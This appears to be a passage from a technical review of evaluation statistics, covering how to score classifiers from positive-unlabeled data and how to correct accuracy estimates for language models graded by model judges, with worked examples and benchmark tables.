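If the screen's scores are normally distributed, as in the earlier example, its AUC is about 0.95 and its AUC against the pool is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.86. A screen with an AUC of 0.90 would get 0.82. Because the prior is the same for both screens, the evaluator can choose the better-ranking one without knowing the prior. But measuring against the pool multiplies the gap between the screens by 1 − π. If 90% of the pool were positive, a gap of 0.05 would shrink to 0.005, and sampling noise could easily hide it.

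She does need the prior to recover the AUC itself. With a prior of 0.25 instead of 0.20, she would calculate 0.98, and with 0.30 she would get 1.01, which is impossible.

Jain and colleagues tested the correction on 12 standard data sets by hiding most of the labels. They used up to 1,000 known positives and 10,000 unlabeled cases, and repeated each experiment 50 times. The uncorrected AUC was too low on every data set. The table shows four of these data sets, with average absolute errors in the last two columns.

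| Data set | Positives in pool | True AUC | Uncorrected AUC | Error after correction, true prior | Error after correction, estimated prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas sensors | 34% | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Satellite images | 9% | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Wine quality | 57% | 0.815 | 0.626 | 0.027 | 0.099 |
| Bank marketing | 10% | 0.884 | 0.842 | 0.007 | 0.088 |

For these figures they corrected the false positive rate at each threshold, dropped impossible points and recalculated the area. This was more accurate than applying the AUC formula directly in 28 of 36 comparisons with the true prior, and less accurate in one.

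They concluded that the corrected measures were uniformly more accurate than the uncorrected ones, but the bank data are an exception. There the estimated prior was off by 0.24 on average, and correcting with it raised the error in the AUC from 0.042 to 0.088 and the error in the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.158 to 0.382. When the prior is poorly estimated, the uncorrected AUC can be more accurate.

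### Two proxy scores

Developers also have to choose among training settings and decide when to stop training. With ordinary labels, they keep the version that is most accurate on validation data held back from training. Many researchers who proposed PU methods did this with validation data that included known negatives. But the intended users of these methods have no known negatives, and if they had some, they could train on them.

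Wang, Wu and colleagues addressed this in the benchmark paper *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*. They propose choosing models by one of two scores that need only PU data. One is the AUC against the pool, which they call the proxy AUC. The other is the proxy accuracy,

2π × (share of known positives flagged) + (share of the pool passed).

For the screen, proxy accuracy is 0.34 + 0.75 = 1.09. Its expected value is the true accuracy plus π, here 0.89 + 0.20, so it orders classifiers exactly as the PU risk estimate does. Choosing by proxy accuracy requires the prior, which sets the weight on the known positives.

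Wang and colleagues proved that a classifier with a higher expected proxy accuracy has a higher true accuracy, and that the same holds for the AUC. These guarantees concern averages over many validation sets, but a developer has only one. Suppose a second screen catches 75% of frauds and flags 10% of legitimate payments, so its risk is 0.13, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the original screen. With 400 known frauds and 10,000 unlabeled payments, the second screen would have the higher proxy accuracy about one time in 20. If only a quarter of that data were available for validation, this would happen about one time in five.

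The benchmark had many more candidates to choose from. Wang and colleagues trained 17 algorithms on two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNette) and two tabular data sets of handwritten digits and letters. For each algorithm and each of three random splits of the data, they tried 10 random settings and scored the model every 100 steps for 20,000 steps, giving 2,000 candidates. The best of so many proxy scores is likely to be too high, so they measured the chosen model on a separate test set with true labels.

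### When the known positives come out of the pool

The PU risk estimator is biased in the one-sample setting, where the labeled positives leave the pool. With a labeling rate of c, the share of positives among the remaining cases is

π_U = (1 − c)π/(1 − cπ).

Suppose analysts identify half of the 2,000 frauds among 10,000 payments. The pool then holds 9,000 payments, 1,000 of them frauds, so its fraud share falls from 0.20 to 0.111. The screen flags 850 of these frauds and 800 legitimate payments, which is 18.3% of the pool. An evaluator who used the two-sample formula would calculate

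0.20 × 0.15 − 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.183 = 0.043

instead of 0.11. The formula subtracts the caught frauds of the whole population from a pool that has lost half of them. In general, the bias of the estimated error rate is

(π_U − π)(t − f),

here −0.089 × 0.75 = −0.067. The second factor is Youden's J, so the estimate is furthest off for the best classifiers. A perfect screen would get an estimated risk of −0.089, however large the samples.

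The bias also affects training. With these numbers, minimizing the estimate would produce a screen that flags any payment with a fraud probability above 43%, not 50%. The non-negative estimator has another problem when half of all cases are positive and half of the positives have labels. Its estimate of the false-alarm part is then zero for any classifier whose false positive rate is a quarter of its true positive rate, which corresponds to a precision of 80%. Below that ratio the estimate is cut off at zero, so removing more false alarms no longer lowers it during training. This is probably why the non-negative estimator flagged too much in the benchmark, with a precision of 77.2% and a true positive rate of 91.0% on one CIFAR-10 task.

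The repair is to put the known positives back into the pool when calculating the last term. With the 1,000 labeled frauds returned, the screen flags 1,650 + 850 = 2,500 of 10,000 payments, and the estimated risk is 0.11. The same result follows from keeping the reduced pool and changing the weights:

R(h) = π E₊[ℓ(h(X), +1) − (1 − c) ℓ(h(X), −1)] + (1 − cπ) E_U[ℓ(h(X), −1)],

where E_U is now the average over the reduced pool. This gives 0.03 − 0.085 + 0.165 = 0.11.

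The evaluator needs to know how her known frauds were collected, because adding them to the pool to correct one bias causes another in the two-sample setting. If her 400 frauds came from a separate list and she added them to a complete pool of 10,000, the screen would flag 27.3% of the combined pool and she would estimate a risk of 0.133. The proxy AUC ranks classifiers correctly in either setting, since removing positives changes only the pool's share of positives.

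Wang and colleagues say they were the first to identify this problem. However, in *Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data*, Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk (2023) had already argued that classifiers designed for two-sample data may perform much worse on one-sample data, and had given a one-sample version of the non-negative estimator.

### What the repair changed

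The table gives test accuracy in percent on two CIFAR-10 tasks, with models chosen by proxy accuracy. Half of the images in each task were positive. The positives were vehicles and birds in the easier task, and birds, cats, dogs, horses and trucks in the harder one. PUSB allows for biased labeling, VPU, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, trains without a prior, and Dist-PU pushes the predicted share of positives toward the prior.

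| Method | Easier task | Easier task, repaired | Harder task | Harder task, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimator (uPU) | 80.2 | 85.9 | 66.2 | 77.2 |
| Non-negative estimator (nnPU) | 82.0 | 85.5 | 74.3 | 77.7 |
| PUSB | 81.5 | 86.2 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| VPU | 84.9 | 86.4 | 77.0 | 77.7 |
| Dist-PU | 81.6 | 87.1 | 73.5 | 72.6 |

The repair usually helped, but Dist-PU got slightly worse on the harder task and fell from 64.0% to 60.4% on one ImageNette task. Without the repair, the two-sample methods became less accurate as the number of labeled positives grew, although more labels should help. Each additional label removed another positive from the pool and increased the bias.

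Many published comparisons applied two-sample methods to one-sample data without adjustment, so they probably understated how well the older methods perform. For example, Garg, Wu and colleagues' 2021 method scored 85.5% and 78.5% on these two tasks. It beat the unrepaired uPU by 5 and 12 points, but was half a point behind the repaired version on the easier task and about one point ahead on the harder one. Most of its apparent advantage over the unrepaired version came from the way the labels were made. Kiryo and colleagues' 2017 experiments did not have this problem because they used the whole training set as the unlabeled pool.

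Researchers have started to adjust for the difference. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) rewrites the objectives of four competing methods for the one-sample setting and uses PU validation data to decide when to stop training.

### Where proxy selection fails

On the easier CIFAR-10 task, choosing by proxy accuracy instead of true validation labels lowered test accuracy by less than three points for every algorithm except Holistic-PU, which tracks how each case's score changes during training. Holistic-PU reached 81.8% when Wang and colleagues chose the model with true labels, but 50.2% when they chose it by proxy accuracy, which selected a model that labeled almost every image positive.

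Sampling error is not a plausible explanation. A 31-point difference in accuracy implies a 31-point difference in expected proxy accuracy, and the standard deviation across the three splits was only 0.1 points, so the failure happened every time. Something in how this method produced or scored its validation predictions must have broken the formula's assumptions. A developer without true labels could still have noticed the fault, because a model that labels everything positive is clearly wrong when half of the cases should be negative.

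The proxy AUC fails more predictably. It ignores the threshold, so selecting by it can yield a model that ranks images well but classifies them badly. For P³MIX-E, which trains on blends of pairs of images, the model selected by proxy AUC had an AUC of 92.6%, compared with 89.6% for the model selected with true labels. But the first model labeled every image positive and was 50.0% accurate. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend selecting models with a score that matches the measure the user cares about. An evaluator who selects by proxy AUC still needs the prior to set a threshold.

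No algorithm was the most accurate on every task. With selection by proxy accuracy, the repaired Dist-PU led on the easier CIFAR-10 task, the repaired PUSB on the harder one, and P³MIX-C and the method of Garg and colleagues on the two ImageNette tasks. Many of the gaps were smaller than the variation between splits. On the easier CIFAR-10 task, the repaired uPU, essentially a method from 2015, was 1.2 points behind the repaired Dist-PU.

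### Constructed labels

All of this evidence comes from fully labeled data sets in which the researchers hid most of the labels. Saunders and Freitas (2022), in *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, reviewed 51 papers that proposed PU methods and found that 42 tested them on such data. The true accuracy is known in these tests, but they are informative about real use only if methods that work on constructed data also work on genuine PU data. Nine of the 42 papers tested only one share of hidden positives, and across those nine the share ranged from 15% to all but one positive.

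In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the labels were constructed so that every positive had the same chance of being labeled, which is seldom true of real labels. Kumar and Lambert (2024) point out in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* that doctors are more likely to diagnose severe cases of a disease. Wawrzeńczyk notes in a doctoral thesis that older and more educated people are more likely to report their illnesses, and describes labels chosen completely at random as extremely rare in practice.

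Uneven reporting can reverse a choice between classifiers even when the choice doesn't depend on the prior. Suppose one fraud screen has an AUC of 0.98 on large frauds and 0.80 on small ones, and another has 0.94 on both. If two-thirds of frauds are large, the true averages are 0.92 and 0.94, so the second screen is better. But if 90% of the known frauds are large, the first screen's measured AUC is 0.96, and it would be chosen. A benchmark that labels positives at random can't detect this error. *PU-BENCH* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,880 evaluations of 18 methods on eight data sets, varying both the share of positives that were labeled and the bias in their selection. According to Wang and colleagues, however, that benchmark assumed validation data with true labels.

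The benchmark images also differ from the evaluator's payments. Half of them are positive, whereas frauds and diseases are usually rare. The researchers know the prior exactly because they set it. The data sets are small, with 4,000 to 20,000 cases, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The classes hardly overlap.

Before relying on a benchmark, a developer could check whether her own labels look random. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) proposes a test that compares a statistic's value on the real labels with its distribution under artificial random labels. In experiments, the test detected various kinds of biased labeling. But a developer who has only reports cannot separate the chance that a case is fraud from the chance that a fraud is reported, so any such test must assume something about which unlabeled cases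 are positive.

Saunders and Freitas recommend training on genuine PU data and then finding the true labels of at least some of the unlabeled cases that the classifier flags. The evaluator could compare the precision measured from those labels with her corrected precision. If customers mostly reported large frauds and the screen caught 92% of the known ones, the formula would give a precision of 0.20 × 0.92/0.25 = 0.74 when the true precision was 0.68. Checking 100 flagged payments would measure precision with a standard deviation of 0.047, which is too large to reveal the difference. Checking 500 would reduce it to 0.021, which is usually small enough.

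## From late 2025: scoring language models with model judges

Language models produce answers faster than people can check them, so human labels are scarce. Developers often have a second language model, called the judge, grade each answer as correct or wrong at little cost, and then report the share it passes. Judges make mistakes, so this pass rate is a biased estimate of the first model's accuracy.

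### The judge as a screening test

If a positive case is an answer that people would call correct, the model's accuracy is the class prior and its error rate is one minus the prior. Suppose a judge passes 85% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the same rates as the fraud screen's, and passes 55% of a model's 10,000 answers. The Rogan–Gladen formula of 1978 then gives the accuracy as

(0.55 − 0.10)/(0.85 − 0.10) = 0.60.

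The raw pass rate also shrinks the differences between models. This judge would pass 62.5% of the answers from a model that is right 70% of the time, so a 10-point gap in accuracy appears as a 7.5-point gap in pass rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; first posted November 2025) proposed the formula as the standard way to report such scores. The formula is also used in industry. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* (2026) explains the same correction for records that a model has labeled.

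The result depends on the judge's two rates. If the judge passes 95% of this model's correct answers instead of 85%, the model's accuracy is 0.45/0.85 = 0.53 rather than 0.60.

### Intervals and the split of labels

To estimate the two rates, people label a calibration set of answers that the judge has also graded. With t and f for the judge's true and false positive rates, J = t − f for Youden's J, p for the pass rate on n answers, θ for the accuracy, and m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected estimate is about

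[p(1 − p)/n + θ² t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀] / J².

With 200 labeled answers, 120 of them correct, the standard deviation in the example is 0.032, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.66. The 10,000 verdicts contribute 4% of the variance, so grading more answers with the judge would hardly narrow the interval.

Lee and colleagues add one correct and one wrong verdict to each calibration group, which improves the interval in small samples. In their simulations, with a judge that passed 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every accuracy they tried. An interval around the raw pass rate almost never did. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two anonymous models' answers, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 0.18 to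 0.27 wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

Lee and colleagues also derived how to divide a fixed number of calibration labels. For a fairly accurate judge, the best ratio of wrong to correct answers is about

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √(f/(1 − t)).

A pilot sample of about 10 correct and 10 wrong answers gives the rates the rule needs. With 200 labels and a pass rate of 0.55, the rule assigns 120 labels to correct answers and 80 to wrong ones. With a pass rate of 0.30, it assigns 69 and 131. A developer can choose the split freely only if she already knows which answers are wrong, for instance from an older graded collection.

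She could also skip the judge and count how many of 200 randomly chosen answers people accept. The standard deviation would be 0.035, hardly more than the 0.032 above. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is more precise than this count. The judge helps most when the model is right half the time. Even then, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers must grade at least 85% of each correctly. For a model that is right 90% of the time, it must grade 93% correctly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

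### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) corrects a judge without dividing by J. It takes the judge's average over all the answers and subtracts the judge's average error on a labeled random sample. Suppose people accept 120 of 200 randomly chosen answers and the judge passes 110 of the same 200. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 5 points too low, so its 55% over all the answers becomes 60%. The standard deviation of this estimate is 0.026. The method requires no assumption about how the judge makes its mistakes, but the labeled answers must come from the same population as the others, and nobody can have trained the judge on them.

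A later version, PPI++, adds a weight λ:

estimate = (share of labeled answers that people accept) + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − its pass rate on the labeled ones).

Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives the original method. PPI++ uses the λ that minimizes variance, which is 0.71 in the example. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed that λ = 1/J reproduces the Rogan–Gladen estimate exactly. That weight is 1.33 for the example judge and grows without limit as J approaches zero, while the lowest-variance λ shrinks to zero.

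The table shows how many random human labels would match the precision of each method when it uses 200 random labels and 10,000 verdicts. The weak judge passes 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones.

| Method | Example judge, model 60% accurate | Example judge, model 90% accurate | Weak judge, model 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Original method (λ = 1) | 360 | 135 | 120 |
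| PPI++ (best λ) | 430 | 280 | 210 |
| Rogan–Gladen (λ = 1/J) | 230 | 80 | 8 |

With the weak judge, the Rogan–Gladen formula with 200 human labels is only as precise as 8 human labels alone. Chen and colleagues proved that, when the labeled answers are a random sample, PPI++ reaches the lowest variance possible in large samples, while the original method has a higher variance and Rogan–Gladen a higher one still. They reach the same minimum by replacing each verdict with the rate at which people accepted the labeled answers that received it. In the example, a pass counts as 0.93 and a fail as 0.20, so the average is 0.55 × 0.93 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.60. If the judge gives ratings from 1 to 5 instead, this version can be more precise than PPI++ because it doesn't assume that human opinion rises linearly with the rating.

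They also compared the methods on 400 to 500 human votes for each of three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, using 10% of the votes as labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++. The 40 to 50 labeled votes alone give an interval about 0.25 wide, so the judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added nothing.

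Other papers extend the method to more measures. *PRECISE*, by Divekar and Majumder, uses it at Amazon to score search rankings with as few as 100 human-annotated queries. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) covers true and false positive rates and the AUC, and allows for covariate shift. In large samples, its estimates are at least as precise as those from the labeled cases alone.

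### What has to stay the same

Bias matters as well as precision, because calibration labels are often older than the answers under test. Suppose the labeled answers come from a collection in which only 40% are correct, and the judge's two rates are the same there as for the new model. The judge passes 40% of the old collection, so its mistakes cancel and the original prediction-powered method makes no correction. It returns 0.55, although the new model's true accuracy is 0.60. PPI++ returns 0.51 because it gives the old accuracy more weight. Rogan–Gladen returns the correct value, 0.40 + 1.33 × 0.15 = 0.60.

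This is label shift, with correct and wrong answers as the classes. Lee and colleagues chose the Rogan–Gladen formula, despite its higher variance, because it remains valid under this shift. In their simulations, which fixed the test accuracy at 0.5 and varied the calibration accuracy from 0.25 to 0.75, the formula was the only one of five estimators that stayed unbiased.

The formula works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and those depend on the questions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5, acting as a judge, was 96% accurate overall but only 57% accurate on ambiguous items. Those items were about 8% of the test and produced 60 of the judge's 68 errors, most of them too lenient. If they made up 30% of another test, the judge's error rate would be about 13%, up from 4%.

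### The limit when the judge is no better than the model

A model judge is most useful when the model it grades is new and people have not yet graded many of its outputs. But a new model may well be better than the judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge grades.

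If a model is right on 90% of answers and a judge fails 20% of them, including every wrong one, the judge is wrong as often as the model. Its verdicts and the human labels have a squared correlation ρ² of 0.44, so with the best correction each human label is as useful as 1/(1 − ρ²), or 1.8, labels used without the judge. In experiments with 2024 models, Dorner and colleagues rarely reduced the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of two, and did so only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. Judges have improved since, but so have the models they grade, and the limit on this reduction depends on which is better.

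Dorner and colleagues also showed that a judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers can still misstate a model's accuracy by up to 10 points in either direction. Without further assumptions, its raw scores rank two models reliably only if their true accuracies differ by more than 20 points.

The ranking can even reverse. Suppose an 84% accurate judge answers yes-or-no questions and passes any answer that matches its own, and two models are right wherever the judge is right. A 90% accurate model matches the judge on those 84% of questions and on the 10% that both get wrong, so it scores 94%. A 95% accurate model shares only 5% of wrong answers with the judge, so it scores 89%.

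Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can leave a large panel with only a few effective votes. If the errors of 32 judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their verdicts reduces the noise only about as much as averaging the verdicts of two independent judges.

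### Reusing the judge's error rates

If the developer knew the example judge's two rates exactly, an estimate from her 200 labels and 10,000 verdicts would be as precise as one from about 5,650 random labels, compared with 430 for PPI++. She might therefore measure the rates carefully once, on one model's answers, and reuse them for every later model. Fiedler examined what happens when the rates differ between models.

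Write Δt and Δf for the new model's rates minus the ones that the developer reuses. The error in the estimated accuracy is

[θ Δt + (1 − θ) Δf] / J.

In the example, the judge passed 95% of the new model's correct answers instead of 85%, so the error is 0.53 × 0.10/0.75 = 0.07. With a judge whose J is 0.25, the same change in the true positive rate would cause an error of 0.21. More labels from the old model or more verdicts on the new one would not reduce either error.

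Comparing two models with the same reused rates is riskier. The false positive rate cancels out, which leaves

estimated gap in accuracy = (gap in pass rates)/J.

The correction therefore multiplies the raw gap by 1/J. If the raw gap has the wrong sign, so does the corrected gap, which is also larger in magnitude.

Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by 0.05. When J was 0.30 for both models, the raw comparison was already biased. As the judge became better at grading the second model, the error from the reused rates grew. When J was 0.60 for the second model, the comparison with reused rates was more biased than the raw one, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++, with labels from each model, stayed close to the intended reliability throughout.

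The same thing happened with real models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judges read each model's reasoning without its final choice and graded whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. To imitate a developer comparing a new model with an established one, Fiedler measured the judge's rates on Qwen's answers only and applied them to both models. The table shows the results with Mistral Large as the judge. Each gap is Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's.

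| Subject | J for Gemma | J for Qwen | True gap | Raw gap | Gap with reused rates | Gap with PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.009 |
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | +0.149 |
| Law | 0.14 | 0.18 | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | +0.011 |
| Engineering | 0.34 | 0.45 | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 | +0.044 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model by about 5 points, but the estimate with reused rates put it 33 points behind. The 95% interval ran from −0.493 to −0.194, so a developer would have confidently concluded that the better model was much worse. The judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and more than 60% of the wrong answers from both. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, led to the same wrong conclusion, with an estimated gap of −0.218.

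Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval ran from −0.635 to +0.528, too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the sign right but overstated the gap threefold, and its interval, 0.059 to 0.237, just excluded the true gap. Because the judge was so weak, the PPI++ estimate rested mostly on the labeled third of the questions, where Gemma probably did unusually well by chance.

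The law result shows that a comparison can be accurate even when the scores behind it are wrong. The judge passed 72% of Gemma's answers when only 33% were correct, but it overrated Qwen by about the same amount, so the raw gap between the two models was almost exactly right.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with an interval for each. A low J is a reason to distrust any corrected estimate. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the developer should not reuse the rates. Both warning signs were clear in biology but not in mathematics, where J was moderate, the interval for the difference included zero, and reusing the rates still produced a high-confidence estimate of a −0.089 gap between two nearly equal models.

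The check also requires human labels for the new model's outputs, so it uses up most of the savings in labeling. With 200 labels for each model, the difference between two estimates of J near 0.75 has a standard deviation of 0.066, so the check would usually miss a true difference of 0.10. But in the example, such a difference shifts the estimated accuracy by 0.07, which is twice the standard deviation of an accuracy estimate made directly from the 200 new labels.

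Calibrating on several models is safer than calibrating on one. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes a regression that models judges' errors, fitted to human labels for five models. The labels took about 200 hours of human work. The regression's largest error was 1.2%, compared with 2.8% for the best voting rule, which rejected an answer if at least 4 of 14 judges did. The regression could still be inaccurate for a new model whose style differs from all five.

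### Bounds on the judge's errors

Some methods still use the judge's error rates but allow for uncertainty in them. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's error rate is below a set limit. Suppose a developer sets the limit at 25% and accepts a 5% chance of approving a model that exceeds it. A judge that fails 15% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones would fail 33.75% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, the method lowers the cutoff on the judge's failure rate to 28.0% to allow for uncertainty in its two error rates.

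To pass, the model then needs an estimated error rate below 17.4%. A test on the 100 human labels alone would require a rate below 17.9%, so this judge doesn't help. If the developer knew the judge's rates exactly, an estimate below 24.0% would be enough. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap, and they worked out how good a judge must be for their test to beat one that uses only the human labels. They concede that tests based on prediction-powered inference are more sensitive, but prefer their own because it shows how good the judge is.

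*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's two rates together by maximum likelihood, but restricts each of the judge's rates to an interval. The default is a 75% interval calculated from the human labels. On data about toxic comments and unsafe answers, the bounds lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, equivalent to having about 10% more labels. Dividing the answers into groups by the judge's confidence and setting bounds within each group lowered the error by up to about 30%.

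The bounds add some bias in exchange for less noise. Shen and colleagues proved that if a developer fixes the judge's rates at slightly wrong values, the resulting bias remains no matter how much data she collects. Wrong values can therefore help when she has few labels but hurt when she has many. When failures are rare, the rate at which the judge fails good answers matters most. For a model that fails 5% of the time, an error in that rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal error in the share of failures that the judge catches.

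### Old error rates or fresh labels

Reused rates suit a developer who follows one model over time. Suppose the example judge's pass rate falls from 55% one week to 51% the next, with 10,000 answers graded each week. If the judge's error rates have not changed, the estimated drop in accuracy is 0.04/0.75, or about 5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Measuring the drop as precisely by hand would take about 5,500 labels a week. If the developer replaces the judge, she can run the new one on the old labeled answers instead of labeling more. If she replaces the model, or its users start asking different questions, the old rates may no longer apply.

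For a new model, an evaluator does better to label a random sample of the model's answers and combine those labels with the judge's verdicts using PPI++. If the judge is weak, the estimate is still almost as precise as one from the labels alone. The labels alone are fairly precise when the model is highly accurate. For example, 200 labels estimate an accuracy of 90% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

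Methods for positive and unlabeled data fit a narrower case, in which the developer has a list of user-reported failures but no confirmed good answers. The PU risk estimator cannot score the model because it needs the class prior, which here is the failure rate she wants to find. But the list gives an upper bound on that rate, just as the known frauds gave one on the share of frauds. The bound is too low if users mostly report failures that the judge catches easily.

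A few fresh labels can replace this ceiling with an estimate. Suppose the judge flags 25% of all answers, and that 68% of the flagged answers and 4% of the passed ones are failures. The developer has people check 100 random answers from each group, then weights the failure rate among flagged answers by 0.25 and the rate among passed answers by 0.75. Her estimate is 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, which is about as precise as labeling 450 answers chosen at random from the whole set. This method requires correct human labels but no assumption about the judge.
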